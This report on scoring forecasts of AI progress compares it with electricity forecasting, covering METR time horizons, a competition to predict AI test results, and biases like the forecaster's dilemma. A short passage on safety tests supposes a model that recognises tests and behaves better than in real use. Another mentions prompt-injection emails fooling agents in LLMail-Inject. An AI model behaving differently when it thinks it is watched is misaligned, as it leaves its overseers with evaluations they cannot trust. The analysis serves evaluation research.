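The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to calling for forecasts. This voluntary code from July 2025 helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to define tiers of systemic risk and to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and companies have to justify them and describe the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

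A company can therefore comply by writing "between 2027 and 2029" without a probability, and nobody could score that estimate. Companies submit their estimates to the EU's AI Office as part of a framework, and the code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could still keep the estimates and score them later if they include probabilities and the companies do not redefine the tiers.

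### Statements that can be scored later

The easiest addition to an evaluation report would be a forecast for the next model. According to dprkay, AECI is now rising by 29 points a year on METR's trend, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If METR's range also applied to the next six months, AECI would rise by about 10, 15 or 23 points at 1.3, 2 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR could publish these gains as its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the best model available to most Anthropic employees on a fixed date. If the gain were 12 points, the forecast's average pinball loss would be about 1, against 2.2 for a reference forecast that extended the earlier rate.

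Such a forecast would test METR's view of the trend, not its estimate of how much AI contributed. The next six months may differ from the last twelve, and a single model can be above or below the trend. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the forecast would have to specify which version of the index counts. One result would prove little, but Anthropic releases models often enough to build a track record within a few years.

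Anthropic apparently makes forecasts of this kind already. METR's description of the data it received, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics". Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not publicly describe details of the forecasts. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help competitors, but the forecasts could still be scored. Anthropic could publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast file (a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number) and release the file after the outcome is known.

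Developers could also forecast how often something will go wrong after release. Suppose a company gives an 80% interval of 5 to 20 unauthorised actions per million agent sessions in the first three months, and a more cautious forecaster gives 2 to 40. If the rate is 12, the company has an interval score of 15 and the cautious forecaster 38, so the company does better because lower scores are better. If the rate is 32, the company scores 15 + 10 × 12 = 135 and the cautious forecaster still scores 38.

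The incidents are hard to count. A company that monitors fewer sessions will find fewer unauthorised actions, so poor monitoring would make a forecast of a low rate look more accurate. An outside auditor could check a random sample instead, but at 10 incidents per million sessions, a sample of 100,000 would contain only one on average. Forecasts of minor failures, which are more common, would therefore be more informative, though they are only indirect evidence about the rare, serious failures covered by the thresholds.

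Threshold judgements can be made scorable in a similar way. A developer could give a 15% probability that a named panel of experts, after six months of access to the model, will conclude that the model had crossed the threshold at release. This would replace the statement that the developer holds its judgement "with some uncertainty". The Brier score would be 0.02 if the panel finds that the model had not crossed the threshold and 0.72 if it finds that it had. The developer should have no say in choosing the panel, which might still be wrong. But after 20 or 30 such forecasts, readers would begin to see whether the developer's probabilities match how often panels find that a threshold was crossed.

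## A competition to predict AI test results

Most scored AI forecasts take months to resolve, and each question gives only one outcome. The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which ran from September to late November 2026, avoided the wait by using existing test results. Entrants wrote programs that gave the probability that a named AI system had answered a particular test question correctly. Stanford University's AI Measurement Science lab (AIMS) organised the competition, one of 16 that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) accepted this year. Testing every system on every question is expensive, so the idea is to run only some of the tests and infer the rest, according to *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), AIMS's April announcement of a similar contest.

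### The task and the data

AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* defines a system as an AI model in one fixed configuration. The same model counts as two systems if it runs in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). An entrant's program receives the text of the question and the system's name, developer, release date and settings, but never runs the system. If the system attempted a question three times, the program has to predict the result of each attempt.

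Entrants could train their programs on a public release of the lab's collection of test results. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 92.1 million responses from 781 systems to 8.4 million questions or tasks in 270 benchmarks. A recorded success can mean that the AI did badly. In LLMail-Inject, for example, it means that a malicious email fooled an AI agent. A program that assumes better models have more successes could therefore make wrong predictions.

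AIMS scored the programs on benchmarks outside the training release. For each pairing of an AI system and a benchmark with at least 80 questions, AIMS split the questions in half. A program could see some of the system's results on the first half, and was scored on its predictions for the second half after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 results. Entrants could let their program choose which results to see or have them picked at random. Programs could consult language models but could not search the web.

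### A score for learning quickly

AIMS calculates the Brier score after each number of results, then takes a weighted average:

Score = 0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

Here B₃ is the Brier score after three results, and so on. In the organisers' illustration, the six Brier scores are 0.22, 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. The first and last scores contribute 0.022 and 0.009, and the middle four together contribute 0.109, for a total of 0.140.

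The weights come from measuring the area under a learning curve, which plots the Brier score against the number of results plus one on a logarithmic scale. The six points, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, are evenly spaced on this scale, so connecting them with straight lines gives each end point half the weight of a middle point. Half of the total weight falls on predictions made after three results or fewer, so a good first guess helps the score. AIMS calculates the score separately for each pairing and weights all pairings equally, so a benchmark with thousands of responses doesn't dominate the overall score.

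The reference forecast is always 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25. Because the weights add up to 1, its final score is also 0.25.

How far a program can beat 0.25 depends on the systems it has to predict. If a system succeeds with probability p and the program answers q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a program can predict a system's overall success rate exactly but cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. The best score the program can get is 0.09 if the system answers 90% of the questions correctly, and 0.25 if it answers half of them correctly, which is the same as the reference forecast's score.

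AIMS also reports calibration error, but only as a diagnostic, because it is sensitive to sample size. The usual version sorts predictions into ten bands, such as 60–70%, and averages the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the observed shares of successes. Even if every response has a 50% chance of success and a program correctly predicts this, the expected gap is 6.3 percentage points with 40 responses and 1.3 points with 1,000.

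### A prediction from two counts

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, describe an entry that ignores the text of the questions. Their program assumes that each pairing has a single unknown success rate. It represents its uncertainty about that rate with a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. Before seeing any results, it uses a starting estimate m, which counts as much as two observations. After n results, of which s are successes, the prediction is

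(2m + s) / (2 + n)

If m is 0.6 and two of the first three results are successes, the prediction becomes 3.2/5, or 64%. If 22 of 31 results are successes, the prediction is 70%, and the Beta distribution has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

Ergun and colleagues calculated the starting estimates from 17.7 million public responses. They gave each benchmark equal weight because two datasets supplied about two thirds of the 11,251 system-benchmark records. The program stores separate estimates for 301 models and uses 0.507 for all others. It is under 8 kilobytes and makes a prediction in about 13 millionths of a second.

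They tested the method on 79 public pairings from 42 benchmarks, with eight random splits of the questions. For each pairing, they calculated the starting estimate without using data from the same family of benchmarks:

| Results seen | Weight on the starting estimate | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.253 | 0.241 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.223 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.200 | 0.146 |
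| 7 | 22% | 0.187 | 0.110 |
| 15 | 12% | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| 31 | 6% | 0.174 | 0.061 |

The weighted score is 0.200, a skill of 20% relative to always answering 0.5. Nearly all of that skill came from counting the revealed results. The starting estimates did not help. Before seeing any results, the program did slightly worse than always answering 0.5, and replacing every starting estimate with 0.5 would have improved the final score very slightly, from 0.2003 to 0.1996. For 46 of the 79 pairings, the program had too little data on the model and had to use the general average.

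The weight given to the starting estimate mattered more. Increasing it from two observations to 32 would have worsened the score from 0.200 to 0.229, because the program would have learned too slowly. Ergun and colleagues chose the weight of two after trying several values on these same pairings, so the 0.200 may slightly overstate the program's accuracy.

The improvement slows because the program gives every question in a pairing the same probability. After 31 results, its remaining uncertainty about the success rate adds only about 0.005 to the Brier score. Most of the rest of the score comes from not knowing which questions the system will get right. If a benchmark were half trivial questions and half impossible ones, this program could not beat 0.25, while one that distinguished between them could score close to zero.

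In the competition itself, Ergun and colleagues ran their program once and reported a score of 0.188, 24.6% below the reference. They did not test the coverage of the Beta distribution's intervals. The competition does not test coverage either, because entrants submit only a probability of success for each question.

### Asking one AI model about another

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tried to improve the first guess by asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They gave Claude the system's name, a few facts about the system, up to eight questions from the benchmark and eight examples of other systems with known scores, then asked what share of the questions the system would answer correctly. Their program moves Claude's answer a quarter of the way towards 50% and counts the result as four observations. If Claude's answer is 90%, the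 program starts at 80%, and after two successes and a failure it predicts (3.2 + 2)/7, or 74%.

Shan and colleagues measured the value of these guesses by calculating how many results a simple counting rule would need to match their squared error. On 277 pairings from the public competition data, the rule would need four results to match Claude's guess, though this estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10. Claude's typical error was 17 percentage points, compared with 20 for always guessing 50%. On 400 pairings from benchmarks they downloaded after their final submission, the rule would need eight results, and Claude's typical error was 13 points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%.

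Claude's guesses also improved predictions on the hidden benchmarks. In five trial runs, the average Brier score before the first result was 0.199 (90% interval 0.166 to 0.227) with the guesses and 0.250 without them, and the guess reduced the error in 33 of 39 pairings. The pairings came from only seven benchmarks, and the guesses made predictions worse on one of them.

The effect on the final score was smaller, because the first guess hardly matters after about seven results. Shan and colleagues simulated 90 runs of the competition with public data:

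| Program | Score | Before the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the system's own results | 0.2020 | 0.250 |
| Their program without a language model | 0.2012 | 0.250 |
| With Claude's guess about the system | 0.1941 | 0.221 |
| Also with Claude's ratings of each question's difficulty | 0.1924 | 0.216 |

The simplest rule, which starts at 50% and counts results, achieved more than four fifths of the full program's improvement over a score of 0.25. Shan and colleagues had used these benchmarks to develop their program, so even the remaining gain may be overstated. On eight benchmarks they had not used, Claude's guess about the system made no measurable difference to the final score.

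Claude predicted differences between systems much better than differences between questions. On four of five large benchmarks, its guesses explained 69–91% of the variation between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7–42% of the variation between questions. Better difficulty ratings could therefore improve predictions a lot, including for programs that already have 31 results.

### Why the reported scores do not give a ranking

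AIMS planned to freeze the ranking and review the leading entries by hand from 1 December, so the scores available so far come from the entrants' own reports. Shan and colleagues scored 0.164 in the run they selected, compared with 0.188 for Ergun and colleagues. This difference is not evidence that Shan and colleagues' program is better, because each submission was scored on a new sample of up to 1,000 responses.

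Shan and colleagues' trial runs show how much the draw matters:

| Version | Runs | Before the first result | After 31 results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Claude | 3 | 0.250 | 0.116–0.143 | 0.158–0.170 |
| With Claude's guess | 5 | 0.176–0.214 | 0.151–0.183 | 0.159–0.195 |
| Final version | 3 | 0.156–0.207 | 0.126–0.175 | 0.130–0.181 |

The final version's three scores differ by up to 0.051, about twice the gap between the two teams. The runs without Claude had a better average score than those with its guess, 0.162 against 0.177, although they started worse. They were also ahead after 31 results, when the first guess has little influence, so they had probably drawn systems whose results were easier to predict. A fair ranking would have to score all the programs on the same responses, and on many more pairings than the eight or nine in each of these runs.

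The comparison with always answering 0.5 also does not show how much the more elaborate methods add. The organisers supplied a stronger baseline, the Bayesian Linguistic Evaluator, which asks a language model about each response separately, but neither team reports a score for it. The rule of starting at 50% and counting results would be another useful baseline, since it scored about 0.20 in both teams' tests on public data.

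### Unseen questions, existing systems

The competition tests whether a program can predict an existing system's results on questions it has not seen. This could make evaluations cheaper. A tester who needs only a rough success rate might stop after a few dozen questions. Benchmark designers could also check how much a language model can already predict about the systems they plan to test.

Predicting the abilities of future systems is a different problem from the one in AIMS. AIMS withheld benchmarks, and the same systems could appear in both the training data and the test. A program also saw up to 31 of a system's actual results, which would not be available for a future system. The 2014 energy competition also used outcomes that already existed, but its entrants always predicted a later month from earlier ones.

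Claude's guesses depended heavily on recognising the system. Given only the system's name, Claude put 82% of pairs of systems in the right order, the same as with the full description. In a separate test with 71 pairings, hiding the name, developer and release date raised Claude's typical error from 14 to 21 percentage points, almost as high as the error from always guessing 50%. Shan and colleagues could not rule out that Claude remembered some published results, because a benchmark that AIMS kept out of its training release could still have been in Claude's training data.

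They looked for evidence in a public table of scores from Epoch AI. For systems released before Claude's training data ended, Claude's guesses ordered pairs correctly 16 percentage points more often than a rule that ranks newer systems higher. For later systems, the advantage was 8 points. A statistical model based on names, developers and release dates lost about as much accuracy on the later systems, so they may simply be harder to order. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, its advantage over the release-date rule was 2 points, with a 90% interval from −1 to 6.

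AIMS could bring the task closer to forecasting by splitting the data by date. Every system in the test would be newer than all the training data, including that of any language model the programs use, and only predictions made before the first result would count. Even then, the programs would be predicting results for systems that already exist, and would have each system's name and release date. Forecasting next year's best score also requires predicting how much better the next systems will be.

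## Which obstacles differ between electricity and AI

Forecasts of future AI systems face several obstacles that AIMS's competition avoided by using existing results. Energy forecasters have met most of them too, but usually in a milder form:

| Obstacle | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few outcomes | Only for forecasts years ahead | Nearly always |
| Uncertain outcomes | Small meter errors | Errors can be as large as the forecast's own uncertainty |
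| Tests that run out | No | Sometimes within about a year |
| Changing conditions | Yes, often gradual | Yes, and AI may speed up its own development |
| Forecasts and tests that alter the result | Occasionally | Often |
| Unpublished results | Some, but markets require metering | Many of the most informative ones |
| No agreed cost of error | For blackouts, not for trading | For nearly every decision |
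| Judging forecasts only after disasters | Yes, but records of quiet days exist | Yes, mostly without such records |

### Few outcomes

If n forecasts with 80% intervals are calibrated and independent, the share of intervals that contain the outcome has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 8.9 percentage points for 20 forecasts and 1.3 points for 1,000. With 20 forecasts, someone whose "80%" intervals contain only 65% of outcomes in the long run still has a 12% chance of getting 16 or more right, which would make them look well calibrated or too cautious.

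Forecasts are rarely independent, in either field. The table shows how many independent forecasts would give the same standard error, using correlations chosen for illustration:

| Set of 80% intervals | Equivalent independent forecasts | Standard error of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One year of hourly demand, correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours | 461 | 1.9 points |
| 20 AI benchmarks on one date, correlation of 0.3 between every pair | 3.0 | 23 points |
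| 1,000 AI benchmarks on one date, same correlation | 3.3 | 22 points |

Hours that are further apart are less correlated, so an energy forecaster who waits gets new evidence. AI benchmarks that come due on the same day depend on the same few models and general trend, so adding 980 benchmarks reduces the standard error by only about one point.

Spreading the deadlines over time helps more. Five yearly rounds of 20 benchmarks would provide as much information as about 15 independent forecasts if the errors in different years were unrelated. But that takes five years, and the errors would be related if the trend were faster than expected for several years.

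Correlation also affects comparisons between two forecasters. The usual method is the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that the errors of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead can be correlated over up to k − 1 steps, so the standard error has to include those correlations. For hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead, this means estimating 23 correlations from thousands of hours of data. Monthly forecasts made a year ahead involve 11 correlations, which can hardly be estimated from perhaps two or three years of data.

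Forecasters can also test a method on past data, as the 2014 energy competition did. This works for statistical trends in AI, but not for human judgement, because people already know what happened. It may fail for language models for the same reason.

### Uncertain outcomes

An electricity meter usually measures power to within about 1%, whereas METR's time horizon is a statistical estimate. Nguyen and Fithian contrast METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, which plots the measured concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

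Errors in measuring the outcome make good forecasts look overconfident. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the true horizon is correct, with a standard deviation of one doubling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. The combined standard deviation is 1.36 doublings, so the forecaster's 80% intervals would contain only 65% of the measured horizons.

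Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the measurement over good forecasts of the truth. He proposed corrected scores that have the same average as if the truth were known. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, write out the correction for the log score. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the measured result is y and the measurement error has a standard deviation of ω, the corrected score is

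log σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²) / (2σ²) + ½ log 2π

Measurement error increases the squared error by ω² on average, so the formula subtracts ω². In the time-horizon example, the average scores are:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Ordinary log score | Corrected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 doublings, correct for the true horizon | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| 1.36 doublings, correct for the measured horizon | 1.73 | 1.50 |

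Lower scores are better, so the ordinary score rewards the forecaster for widening the distribution and the corrected score does not.

Wind forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, scored a forecast of wind speed in Wisconsin against 744 hourly measurements. The CRPS was 0.82, but they calculated that it would have averaged 0.73 against the true wind speed. They used a different correction, which averages the score over the true values that are plausible given the measurement. This brought the CRPS back to 0.73 and reduced the standard deviation of the individual scores from 0.67 to 0.48. The method needs a distribution of true values, which weather services can take from long records. For AI, the distribution would have to come from someone's forecast, and the choice of forecast could affect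 the score.

Both corrections also require knowing the size of the measurement error, which can change. METR's intervals for earlier models implied a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings. With the same correct forecast as before, the average ordinary log score would have been 1.55 for those models and 1.85 for Opus 4.6, which would look like a decline in skill. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns that even a proper score may not rank forecasts accurately if their outcomes have different amounts of noise.

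Neither correction removes a systematic error, such as the 2.3-fold error in METR's human completion times that ErnestScribbler considered. Forecasts of the published figure, like Cotra's, need no correction, but METR's methods and errors still affect their scores.

### Tests that run out

When the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The revision means the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they roughly show how long such a test stays useful. If the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), rose steadily over those 14 months, the best score went from 10% to 90% in only about nine months. A two-year forecast made at the launch would have come due after the test could no longer separate strong models.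 A forecast of nearly 100% would look right whether the forecaster expected modest or enormous progress beyond the test.

The record score on an AI benchmark never falls, so once it nears the maximum, there is little left to forecast. Electricity forecasting doesn't have this problem. A wind farm's output is also limited, by the farm's capacity, but it falls again when the wind drops, so the next day's forecast is as informative as the last.

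METR's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models became very uncertain because horizons can grow without limit, while its tasks only go up to a certain length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build new ones.

Evaluators can connect an old test to a new one by giving both to the same models. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one. Its log odds are 2.2 and −0.8, so the new test is harder by 3.0 units. If a later model scores 60% on the new test, its log odds are 0.4. That equals 3.4 on the old test's scale, or a score of about 97%. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks in a similar way, so forecasters can predict a single index over several years, even as models approach the maximum score on individual tests.

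The method assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that scores on both rise along the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would change the distances between models, but perhaps not their order. Nguyen and Fithian also note that such an index is harder to interpret than a length of time.

Beyond some length, longer tasks may no longer measure a distinct ability. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they usually divide a project of many months into smaller parts. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage the division themselves, they might make progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself difficult. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

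### Changing conditions

Forecasts built on past errors assume that the future will resemble the past. Energy forecasters have seen this assumption fail, for example when a cable fault restricted the Hornsea 1 wind farm a day after the competition's historical data ended. Data centres are now making electricity demand less predictable too.

In AI, changes in training methods have altered the rate of progress. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of ability, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been too low by a factor of 3.3 after one year at the new pace and 11 after two.

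Wind forecasters deal with gradual change by giving recent data more weight, which makes their estimate of the trend noisier. Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs implies that basing a one-year forecast on the last 6 months instead of the last 24 makes the typical error 41% larger if the trend has not changed. This effect is small for wind farms because hourly data give them more than 4,000 observations in six months, but AI companies release only a few leading models in that time.

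Forecasters can also put probabilities on several possible trends. The forum analysis forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Someone who gives this slowdown a 30% chance, and expects threefold growth if it happens, should put the 15% quantile of next year's growth at about threefold, even if tenfold growth is the most likely result. The resulting distribution reflects the forecaster's uncertainty, but the 30% is a judgement, and there have been too few past changes in training methods to check such probabilities.

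It's also unclear how widely a change in trend applies. Epoch AI notes that few benchmarks cover enough generations of models to test for acceleration, and that those it used mostly concern programming and mathematics. Developers can train models more easily on such tasks because a computer can check the answers. A forecast for tasks that are harder to check may need a different trend.

AI-assisted research also creates a feedback loop. Solar power has one too, since cheaper panels lead to more installations, which make panels cheaper again. But the solar loop took decades and left a long record of costs and production, while METR's first thorough estimate of the effect inside an AI company dates from November 2026.

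### Forecasts and tests that change the result

A forecast of electricity demand can change demand. If a grid operator predicts a shortage and asks customers to use less, the shortage may never happen. The operator then has to estimate what demand would have been without the request. In most hours, however, customers don't know the forecast, so it doesn't affect them.

Lerch and colleagues mention marketing research on forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. A sales forecast, for example, can influence which products a company develops or advertises. Similarly, AI developers may treat a forecast that a benchmark score will reach 90% as a target and direct training towards that kind of task. The forecast then comes true, but the score becomes a less reliable indicator of how well the AI does other work.

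Forecasts of AI progress can also lead investors to speed it up and governments to slow it down. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart has presumably convinced many people that investments in AI will pay off, which would help fund further progress. They also write that the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI down, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. If the campaign succeeds, a forecast of fast progress could turn out wrong partly because people believed it.

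Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, though they can still train on similar ones. Forecasters can also state their assumptions, for example by predicting the score if no government restricts AI development. But such a forecast can't be scored if a government does, and this can bias the forecaster's track record. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely without intervention, and governments intervene in half of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. The correct forecast is a 50% chance of fast progress without intervention. Yet only a third of the cases that can be scored will show fast progress, so the forecaster will seem to have overestimated its chance.

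Safety tests have a further problem that electricity meters do not, because an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. Suppose testers observe forbidden actions in 1% of trials, and the model never takes such actions when it recognises a test. The rate in normal use is then 2% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 20% if it recognises 95% of them. Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of the 1%, but doesn't show which of these rates is right. More realistic tests and checks on real use both help, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

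### Unpublished models and results

Forecasters of electricity demand can usually get the data they need. Wind-farm owners may keep some details confidential, but a market has to meter their output to pay them. AI companies have no comparable obligation to publish what their internal models can do.

A forecast of the best AI model may be impossible to score if that model is internal to a company. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, the internal model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting results for public models, but people who worry about automated AI research care most about the internal ones.

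Selective publication is another source of error. Suppose a developer tries five equally good versions of a test set-up, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and publishes only the best score. That score will be about 6 points too high on average. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

Outside assessors with access to internal data can answer some of these questions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR had enough access to state a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. For risks from misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of each model at release.

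When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That is better than no disclosure, but readers can't repeat the analysis. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

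### No agreed cost of error

A wind producer can choose which quantile of its forecast to bid because the market sets penalties for surpluses and shortfalls. A grid operator has to judge the cost of a blackout, but it knows the price of reserve. People who use AI forecasts often disagree about both the harm from preparing too little and the cost of preparing.

Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before an automated coder (AC) arrives. Being late costs a certain amount per year, and being early costs another amount per year because the money could have gone elsewhere. The best date to plan for is again a quantile, and Lifland's forecast from December 2025 gives these dates:

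| Cost of a year's delay compared with being a year early | Quantile | Planning date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as high | 10% | 2027 |
| Equal | 50% | 2032 |
| One ninth as high | 90% | 2085 |

The three governments could all use the same published distribution, as wind producers with different penalties can, and still plan for dates 58 years apart. But as with large blackouts, the rule fails if the harm does not grow in proportion to the delay.

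Without agreement on how much each kind of error matters, it is also harder to say which forecasting method is best. Nguyen and Fithian use Murphy diagrams, which compare methods at every probability threshold at which someone might act. For example, a company that loses four times as much from a failed task as it gains from a successful one should give the task to an AI model only if the chance of success is above 80%. A method that scores better at every threshold is better under every proper score, so users who weigh errors differently can all agree to use it. In their comparison, the new statistical models did better than the baseline at nearly all thresholds above 40%. Below that, the choice could depend on how the user weighs errors. The scores at individual thresholds are also noisy, so Nguyen and Fithian averaged over neighbouring thresholds.

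### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge a forecast only after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists attributed superior skill to the few economists who had predicted it.

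Lerch and colleagues show why this kind of evaluation is misleading. In their simulation, outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect forecaster knows part of what determines each outcome and gives the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always gives the long-run distribution. The extremist has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. These are the average CRPS values over 10,000 rounds:

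| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but the best if we look only at the extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. After a disaster, an honest forecaster will look worse than one who always predicts disaster. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. If the perfect forecaster could predict nearly everything, they would score best on the extreme outcomes too.

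If a forecast of a yes-or-no event receives a Brier score only when the event happens, its expected score is r(1 − p)², where r is the true probability and p is the forecast. Lower scores are better, so the best forecast is p = 1, whatever r is. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that exaggeration is not penalized when the event doesn't happen, because nobody evaluates the forecast.

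The same applies to warnings about dangerous AI capabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 new models a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, an alarmist gives each 90%, and two of the models do cause one:

| Models counted | Brier score, 10% each time | Brier score, 90% each time |
|---|---|---|
| The two with incidents | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| The 18 without incidents | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All 20 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

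Someone who looks only at the two incidents would conclude that the alarmist was right. It is just as misleading for a critic to list only the warnings that no incident followed, because that would give the best score to someone who always puts the risk at zero.

To avoid both errors, developers and forecasters would have to record a probability for every model, including those they consider safe. Readers could then group the forecasts by stated probability and check their calibration. Lerch and colleagues explain that the dilemma comes from grouping forecasts by outcome rather than by stated probability. Grid operators already have such records because they save forecasts for ordinary days as well as days with shortages.

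Forecasters who care mainly about extremes can also use a weighted version of the CRPS:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The weight w(x) might be 1 above a dangerous level and 0 below it. Because it applies to thresholds, not outcomes, a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of exceeding the dangerous level is penalized each time the outcome stays below it. With all the weight on the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster in the simulation scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The weighted score makes gross exaggeration easy to detect, but it would take many outcomes to show who has real knowledge of rare events. In several of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, tests based on the ordinary log score were at least as good at distinguishing two forecasts.

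Most warnings about AI do not include a probability. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of chemical, biological or similar risks. The companies could not prove that the models were dangerous, but could not rule it out. Their position is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, such as 2% or 40%. The absence of an attack would not show that the warning was wrong, because the risk may have been small but worth guarding against, or the safeguards may have worked.

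Developers could instead forecast the result of a controlled trial, such as how many more novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help than without it. The trial would give a result whether or not the public version has safeguards. But a harmless laboratory task is only a rough substitute for making a weapon. Each trial also takes time and money, so there would still be few outcomes.
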